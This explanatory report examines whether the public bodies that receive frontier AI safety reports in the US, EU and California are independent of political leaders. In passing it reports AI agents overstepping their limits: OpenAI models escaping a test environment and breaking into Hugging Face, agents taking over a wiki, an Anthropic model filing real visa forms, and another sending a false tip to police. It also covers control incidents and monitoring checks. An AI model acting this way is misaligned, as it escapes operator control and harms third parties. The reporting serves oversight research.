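# Independence of AI regulators from political leaders, and whether reports to them can check a government

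## What is reported about frontier AI, and what makes the recipient independent?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same abilities that make these models useful can help an attacker break into computer networks or make a weapon, and the models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend. Governments have therefore begun to ask developers what they are building, how they have tested it and what has gone wrong. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had made it compulsory to report incidents with general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

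A frontier AI report is information that a developer of frontier AI models gives to a public body, the recipient, whether or not a law requires it. Most recipients answer to incumbents: the president, governor, prime minister or European commissioner currently in power, and their close appointees. This matters much more when the worry is the government itself than when it is a careless company, because leaders who dislike what a report reveals may be able to dismiss, silence or bypass the officials who read it.

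### Four kinds of report

A safety framework, such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, is a developer's plan for handling dangerous capabilities. It covers which capabilities the developer looks for, at what point it adds safeguards, and how it decides whether to release a model. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) made them compulsory for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish their frameworks on their websites, review them every year and justify any material change within 30 days, and they face a penalty if they fail to follow them. New York requires an identical framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they publish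 the framework directly, so no official can withhold it.

Test results show what a model could do when the developer, or an outsider, tried to make it do harm. California requires large developers to publish summaries of these results by the time they release a model. They can do this in the "system card", the technical document that companies already publish with a new model. In the EU, developers that have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) give their results to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, in a Model Report before they put a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the report covers the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and mitigated its risks. Developers must comply with the EU AI Act, but they can show that they do without signing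 the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand model reports and other documents under Article 91 of the Act, with fines for developers that refuse.

Some testing still depends on developers' agreement. By July 2026, shortly before those powers began, Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA analyse its Mythos model, while the Commission was still negotiating the terms of its own tests, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

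California requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use", meaning models that the company runs internally. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a similar schedule adopted in Illinois. Cal OES runs a secure portal for California's filings, which it describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. California law exempts the filings from public-records requests and restricts them to staff with a specific need to know. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's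 privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Developers send incident notices to a public body after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had notified the European Commission by 23 July. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable under the Act, which would make the notice compulsory, although the Commission could not yet enforce the duty. In California, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the same attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The state's SB 53 covers incidents that involve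 death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that injured nobody can fall outside all of these.

The scope of the European reporting duty is also somewhat unclear. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed a second incident report from OpenAI, after outside researchers found that thousands of agents had taken over DseWiki, a German site for software developers, and used it as a noticeboard. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes the Act as not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to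 require one. Deadlines vary. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where someone's life is in imminent danger. Illinois allows 72 hours for most incidents, and so will New York when its law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Each kind of report is compulsory in some places and voluntary in others. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so developers provide information to federal bodies largely through voluntary agreements.

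All these documents describe companies and their models, and California's statute limits how much they could reveal about a government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government", and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer that supplies a federal agency might therefore not have to tell the state about the risks that the agency's lawful use creates.

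### Independent of whom, and on what evidence

AI law mostly uses "independent" to mean independent of industry. Under the EU AI Act, the organisations that assess high-risk AI systems must be independent of the systems' providers and operators (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither rule requires the assessor or auditor to be independent of ministers or governors.

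Independence from industry is valuable, and the Hugging Face case shows how its absence can limit an investigation. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission, but OpenAI limited them to an 18-day window, and they agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been. Political independence is a separate protection, which shields a body's officials from direction, dismissal or retaliation by incumbents. An inspector with no financial ties to developers may still lose her job for embarrassing the governor, and a commission protected from the governor may be full of people who hope to work for the companies they oversee.

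The California office that found no duty to report the Hugging Face attack is part of the administration of Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Mission Local reports no instruction from Newsom, and the wording of the statute is enough to explain the decision, so the case doesn't show whether the office is independent of him. But the same office would also decide whether an incident that embarrassed the governor had to be reported, and outsiders would have little to check its decision against.

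The other distinction is between formal and actual independence. Formal independence is the protection written in law. Actual independence is how freely officials act, and it shows only in their conduct, for instance when they publish something their superiors would rather not see. An official can have one without the other. An official with a guaranteed term may soften a finding because she wants a second term, while another whom the minister could dismiss tomorrow may speak freely because firing him would cause a scandal. Formal independence is much easier to compare across countries because anyone can look up the law, so it is a reasonable place to start, but a comparison should also examine how officials behave.

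### How incumbents control a recipient

Political control of a regulator usually begins with appointment, and leaders who choose a loyal head may never need to give that person an order. The usual protection is a fixed term that outlasts a change of government, so that new leaders inherit their predecessors' choice. But a fixed term does little if leaders can end it early. At-will removal lets them dismiss an official for any reason or none, and that possibility alone can make officials cautious. For-cause protection restricts dismissal to stated faults such as neglect of duty. US independent commissions, multi-member agencies whose members serve fixed terms, had both protections until June 2026, when the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the 1935 precedent that had shielded commissioners from dismissal.

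A government can stop an inquiry without openly forbidding it, by giving the regulator too little money to staff it. When the EU gained its enforcement powers over frontier developers in August 2026, the unit responsible for using them had 36 people, according to The Next Web. Having its own funding, such as fees or a levy, can partly protect a regulator from politicians, but fees from developers may make it dependent on industry instead.

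Incumbents can also instruct officials to drop a file, delay a letter or soften a summary. A statutory ban on such instructions gives officials legal grounds to refuse, although refusing takes courage if the person who gave the order can dismiss them.

Control of legal action matters because a recipient without its own lawyers has to persuade another department to sue a developer that breaks the law. In California, the Office of Emergency Services reads the reports, but only the attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, can seek SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The office therefore cannot punish a developer itself, but the governor cannot block a case by controlling the office. In November 2026, three months after Snow's testimony, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under a law against unfair and fraudulent business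 practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He did so even though OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about half of the $366 billion in AI venture capital that California attracted in 2026. This is only one case, and OpenAI had made the attack public itself, so the suit is weak evidence of what would follow a confidential report. New York gives enforcement powers to both its new AI office and its attorney general, according to Davis Polk.

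A recipient that controls publication can keep a problem from everyone else, and a statutory duty to publish guards against this. California has a partial duty. Its Office of Emergency Services *may* pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 it *must* send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary. The summary is anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or national security. Illinois also puts a duty on the developer. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that within 30 days of receiving its yearly audit, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency. Because the company publishes the redacted copy itself, the agency can't suppress it.

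Finally, incumbents can leave a body intact and transfer its task to a friendlier one. A mandate in statute protects against this because only the legislature can then move the task, whereas a leader can usually undo what an executive order or ministerial decision set up. But a statute can itself allow the task to move. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent, even if it doesn't require any report to California.

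### Five tests

These instruments overlap, and five questions cover most of the ground:

1. **Who can dismiss the head, and on what grounds?** Politicians appoint the heads of most public bodies, so the power to end an appointment usually separates one body from another more clearly than the power to make it.
2. **Who can give instructions?** What counts is whether a superior may lawfully direct how officials handle a particular report.
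3. **Who decides on publication?** The answer may be the recipient, its superior, the developer or the statute.
4. **Who can start enforcement?** A recipient that depends on another office's lawyers can go no further than that office allows.
5. **Who can abolish or bypass the body?** Budget cuts belong here too, since a body without staff has in practice lost its task.

The table gives the starting point for each recipient. It includes independent commissions, the traditional American design for a protected regulator, although the three state laws do not use them. The New York entry is based on IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and the information on which agency Illinois chose comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CAISI is the US government's testing centre for frontier models.

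| Recipient | Legal home | Official above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive departments | Federal executive branch | President |
| CAISI | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Independent commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission | Each commission's own Act of Congress | President, who appoints the members |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Responsible commissioner |
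| California Office of Emergency Services | Governor's office | Governor |
| New York's AI office under the RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | Superintendent of financial services |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | State executive branch | Governor |
| Illinois attorney general (incident notices) | State constitution | None; voters elect the attorney general |
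| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Secretary of State |

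## What happens to reports sent to executive departments and the White House?

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the Department of Commerce. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal departments, and Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. The AI policy database AGORA now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. It is unclear how many reports developers had filed before the revocation, if any.

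Biden could create the reporting duty without anyone else's agreement, and Trump could end it the same way. Trump's later arrangements for frontier AI reports also depend on the president's decision alone.

### Classified tests for new models

Trump signed his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. According to SOFX, a defence news site, much of the urgency came from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find critical software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had released the model confidentially in April to about 50 organisations, and later to nearly 200 in more than 15 countries. A private company was therefore choosing which organisations could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

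The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set a 60-day deadline for the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which defends civilian networks). They had to build a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of a model's cybersecurity abilities, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to show their models to the government early.

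Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together to receive it before everyone else. The public may wait longer, because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners. Developers can decline all of this, and the order states that it authorises no compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

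The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the director does not have to consult NIST about a particular model.

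The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the officials who run the tests and their superiors decide. It does not require the agencies to tell Congress, the states or the public what the tests found. Its closing provisions also deny everyone a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue under the order to see the assessment of its own model.

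The benchmark is also limited to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model for being able to help someone make a biological weapon or for evading its developer's control.

### From 90 days to 30

A May 2026 draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with each covered model. The final order cut this to 30 days, according to a Tech Policy Press comparison of the two texts. Some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them, but both versions ruled out compulsory approval.

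Trump declined to sign the earlier version on 21 May and cancelled an Oval Office event with technology executives. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). SOFX also attributes the delay to concern that a 90-day window would put US companies at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors. Trump signed the shorter version twelve days later.

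Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, now works for the lobbying firm BGR. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he called the change a "minor win" for the industry and for advocates such as the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, and thought the rest of the order was substantially the same as earlier drafts. His account doesn't establish who persuaded the president. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether 30 days is enough to test a model properly, because the tests are secret. But the episode shows that the president could cut a security review by two thirds for competitive reasons without needing any other body's approval.

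### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not disclose the document, the measures used in testing or when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

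Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the framework. The order describes only the benchmark as classified. The framework sets out how a developer submits a model, what access the government gets and how the two choose partners. Parts of it may involve classified matters, but the White House could presumably publish a version without them. Until it does, outsiders can't check the agencies' treatment of a particular company against the framework's rules.

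### Reports that stay inside the company

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The same day he signed Executive Order 14434, which required federal agencies to use the new term where the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The change seems to be a matter of vocabulary. *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, under guidance to the Marine Corps, the term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI and existing rules remain in force.

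Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they report. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

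No public body receives these reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a method of testing. This partly protects the findings from politicians, since the president cannot dismiss a company's directors. But the accord doesn't require the directors to publish what they learn or pass it to anyone who could act on it, and their companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the administration.

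### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Trump wrote that the group would report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

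Most of what outsiders know about the group's charter comes from a Wall Street Journal account, summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The group must review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other AI incidents, and recommend better ways to respond using the government's existing powers. The industry will remain mainly responsible for managing risk. The White House can extend the group's term or transfer its functions to an agency. Its members include Vance, Wiles, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so Wiles belongs to a body that reports to her.

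Bessent's department also shares responsibility for the classified benchmark. In an interview published the day before Trump announced the group, Bessent criticised AI leaders' warnings of existential risk as alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. He may be right, but an official who tests models for his department would know his view before deciding how to word an alarming result.

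The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the group's 120 days from that meeting, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. The members set up three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson the one on law enforcement, while Sacks leads a study of AI risks (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). The president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs, will produce that study. According to the White House, the members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*).

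No interim report has appeared. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to an administration statement covered in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The public record of the group's work is mostly such statements and interviews with its leaders.

### What the government wants to hear about

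The group's first case came from Anthropic. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August, but the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the government about the applications itself, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The group's leaders responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

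Delay is a problem. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. CNA reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their models' escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

But the group's demand created no new legal duty. Clayton used the visa case to explain why the group was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). So far, the government has published only voluntary guidance. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. These include keeping agents away from systems they do not need, preserving evidence, and checking that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before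 restarting. Developers should also share information on incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The final practice is to tell the public as early as feasible, "where appropriate".

The practices centre on what the agencies call a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition fits the visa applications well, but it excludes the cases that matter most for restraining a government. If an agency told a model to compile files on the president's critics and the model obeyed, there would be no control incident to report, even if the instruction was unlawful, because the agency would be the operator and the model would be following its instructions. The exclusion isn't a flaw, since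 the practices are meant to catch models that escape their operators' control, but better reporting of control incidents would still reveal little about how officials use the models.

Reports can also give political leaders in office leverage over the companies that send them. Hoefer observes that a candid report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, information that would be as useful to a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. In November the group discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. A developer has less reassurance, because it reports to a group whose chair told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, and whose leaders include the head of one of those two bodies.

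The Justice Department has also moved decisions on AI cases closer to its political leadership. On 5 November it announced its own task force, co-chaired by the Attorney General or people he designates. At the task force's request, prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This coordination can stop two offices from pursuing the same company, but it also lets senior appointees learn of a case before it begins, when they can still stop it quietly.

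### The five tests

The classified review and the Super Intelligence Force do badly on all five tests, for much the same reasons.

| Test | Classified review under Order 14409 | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the head? | The president | The president |
| Who can give instructions? | The president and the Defense Secretary, who is above the NSA | The president, to whom the group reports together with the chief of staff |
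| Who decides on publication? | The agencies for test results, the White House for the framework | The White House |
| Who can start enforcement? | Nobody, because taking part is voluntary | The FTC or the Justice Department, under existing law |
| Who can abolish or bypass it? | The president, by a new order | The president, who can also let its 120 days run out |

The answers in the first row affect all the others. An NSA director who concluded that a model was dangerous could refuse to change the finding, but the president could replace her and ask her successor to change it. The director could not cite a duty to publish the finding, and she would have no obvious civilian outlet for it because CAISI's publications have been halted.

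None of this is evidence that Trump or his staff have suppressed a test result, though outsiders would be unlikely to know if they had, since neither the results nor the rules are public. The arrangements may work well for the order's purpose, which is to warn the government about models that could help attackers. A president who wants to protect hospitals and power grids has good reason to act on such a warning. He has less reason to act when the finding is awkward for him, for example because it concerns a company he favours or a model his own departments depend on.

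### Why a government might want it this way

There are strong reasons for secrecy about AI models' cyber capabilities. A published benchmark would show attackers which kinds of break-in the best models can carry out, and developers could train their models to do well on tests they had seen. Developers also have to trust the government with unreleased models, and the order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property.

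Speed is another reason, since a commission that must vote and hear objections would take longer to respond than a few officials who can speak directly to the president. Clayton told an interviewer that the government had "immediately" instructed Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected and to patch their systems.

There is also a democratic argument for presidential control. If the president directs everyone who handles the reports, voters know whom to blame when something goes wrong, whereas independent officials might ignore an elected government's priorities. Clayton appealed to a similar idea when he argued that Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat". The midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that voters do sometimes hold a president's party responsible. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global risks, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth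 or fifth largest cause of the Republicans' heavy defeat (Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). But voters could not have punished the government for ignoring a classified finding, because they would not have known about it. The concerns that NDTV describes during the campaign were electricity bills, jobs and the chance of losing control of AI, all of which voters could judge from public information.

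Critics also worry about how the government could use unchecked discretion over developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also finds no established criteria for trusted partners, although early access to a leading model could be very valuable to a bank or security company. A developer may therefore be unable to predict whether its model will count as covered, or to show that the government treated a rival more leniently.

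The order gives officials no power to block a release, but they have other ways to press a company. Before Trump signed it, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and litigation over the designation was still pending in June, according to SOFX. The NSA is part of the same department. A developer in that position might reasonably doubt that its participation is voluntary or that its model will be assessed neutrally.

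The federation proposes that research centres with federal funding, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies make the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for partners. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on developers for money, so they would add expertise and independence from industry. They would add less political independence, because their sponsors include the Defense Department and the agencies would still decide what to do with the assessment and whether anyone else saw it.

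A law could send the reports outside the executive, to Congress, whose members the president cannot dismiss. Wiblin sees some signs that large majorities in the new Congress might back compulsory incident reporting to Congress, though he calls them less clear than the support for other measures. The president could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

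## What happened to the US standards agency that tests frontier models?

The classified review that Trump ordered in June 2026 overlaps with work that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body, was already doing. CAISI tests frontier models for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and until June it could publish its findings. Between April and November 2026, CAISI lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish, and its staff were reportedly asked to report informally to the White House. No law prevented these changes, so they happened without Congress changing one.

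### A research unit without a statute

The Biden administration founded CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under the executive order that also created the first federal reporting duty, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but kept the institute. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes it as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director. The director answers to the secretary of commerce, who answers to the president, and the president can dismiss both.

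Political leaders set CAISI's tasks. Secretary Howard Lutnick designated it as industry's main point of contact in the government, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen assignments, from measurement research to national security evaluations. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out these responsibilities. So the law doesn't give CAISI's director a fixed term, oblige the centre to publish, or stop a superior from telling it what to test.

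CAISI also can't require a developer to hand over a model. It relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these under its founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release and study them afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards might hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

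By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. But NIST's list of CAISI news, as of 4 June 2026, includes only a handful of model evaluations. Two cover models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the joint tests with the UK's institute date from before the 2025 renaming. Most results seem to have gone only to the government and the developers, even before CAISI was told to stop publishing.

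CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Transformer puts this year's figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By that count, the British budget is almost six times as large. At the end of September, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring.

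### The 2025 renaming

Kelly left in February 2025, weeks after Trump returned to office. On Trump's first day, the government's personnel office had suggested that agencies consider dismissing employees still in their probation period, who are easier to fire, and this included virtually all the institute's staff, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The dismissals didn't happen, and the personnel office later clarified that it was not ordering any.

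On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In a public statement, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. He said CAISI would still check that commercial AI met the country's security standards.

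The mission changed too, according to *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025). The old institute was supposed to advance the science of AI safety with academia and civil society, whereas the new centre would serve industry and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Oduro, who works at the research institute Data & Society, adds that civil society groups had struggled to get their concerns into the old institute's work as well.

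The episode shows how easily a new government can change CAISI's purpose, though it is entitled to redirect a research unit and its decision was public. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* covers American models, foreign models and international competition. It doesn't include examining how the government uses AI, although CAISI has separately agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase.

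### Collin Burns and the missing announcement

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials felt the administration's feud with Anthropic was behind the request. Transformer also reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of antipathy toward the company. The Associated Press reports that he was "fired".

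The Commerce Department has said more about the succession than about Burns's departure. Chris Fall took over the same month, and a Commerce official later told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. That is consistent with the department unexpectedly losing its first choice and needing a stand-in, but it doesn't explain why Burns had to go. There could have been a respectable reason, since Burns had just come from Anthropic and would have been testing its models and those of its competitors, but none of these accounts gives one. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was still asking Lutnick for the specific justification.

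Burns's departure after four days is well established, but the explanation for it relies on what unnamed officials believed. If they were right, the White House removed him because of where he had worked, before he could have published anything it disliked. His successors would have learned that they can lose the job over a connection with a company out of favour.

Fall was in charge when CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The announcement later disappeared from the website. People who spoke to the Journal said White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they completed the executive order on frontier models. Transformer attributes the removal to the Commerce Department and says it gave no explanation. Both accounts could be true, because Commerce runs the website and may have been following the White House's instruction. NIST's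 own list supports the reports that the announcement was removed. On 4 June it still showed an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 1 May but not the agreements announced four days later.

There is no sign that anyone cancelled the agreements. Taking down the page only made it harder for outsiders to learn which companies were submitting models and on what terms.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. This report, too, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. In response, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called Trump's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross's work, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

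The article describes a struggle over who would test models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers. The White House published a national security memo in the same week as the order. Its section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI.

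CAISI kept testing models, but its results had little influence on the administration's decisions. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model involved only days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities. According to Transformer, the decision nevertheless resulted from a contest among people with influence over the president, including Bessent, Sacks and Wiles. CAISI also had little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

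The first known objection from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Budd (2026) accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that open findings help other researchers. He also said CAISI had been useful in showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and where DeepSeek's were insecure. He asked the two officials to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He sent copies to Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles and the head of the NSA, among others. The Office of Senator Ted Budd made the letter public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

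The letter also shows that the instruction to halt dates from early June at the latest, because Budd was responding to the Journal's article of 9 June. Some accounts place the halt in August, probably because the Associated Press reported on 8 November that Congress started asking in August why CAISI had stopped making its reports public. That is the date of the questions, not of the halt. It fits a letter that Khanna sent to Lutnick on 13 August, but Budd had asked seven weeks earlier.

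### What CAISI published afterwards

"Stopped publishing" is too strong. At least four pieces of CAISI's work have reached the public since 9 June:

- **17 July:** an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- **23 July, updated 12 August:** a joint assessment with the UK institute of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- **16 October:** the voluntary practices for handling AI incidents, which CAISI issued with the NSA and CISA.
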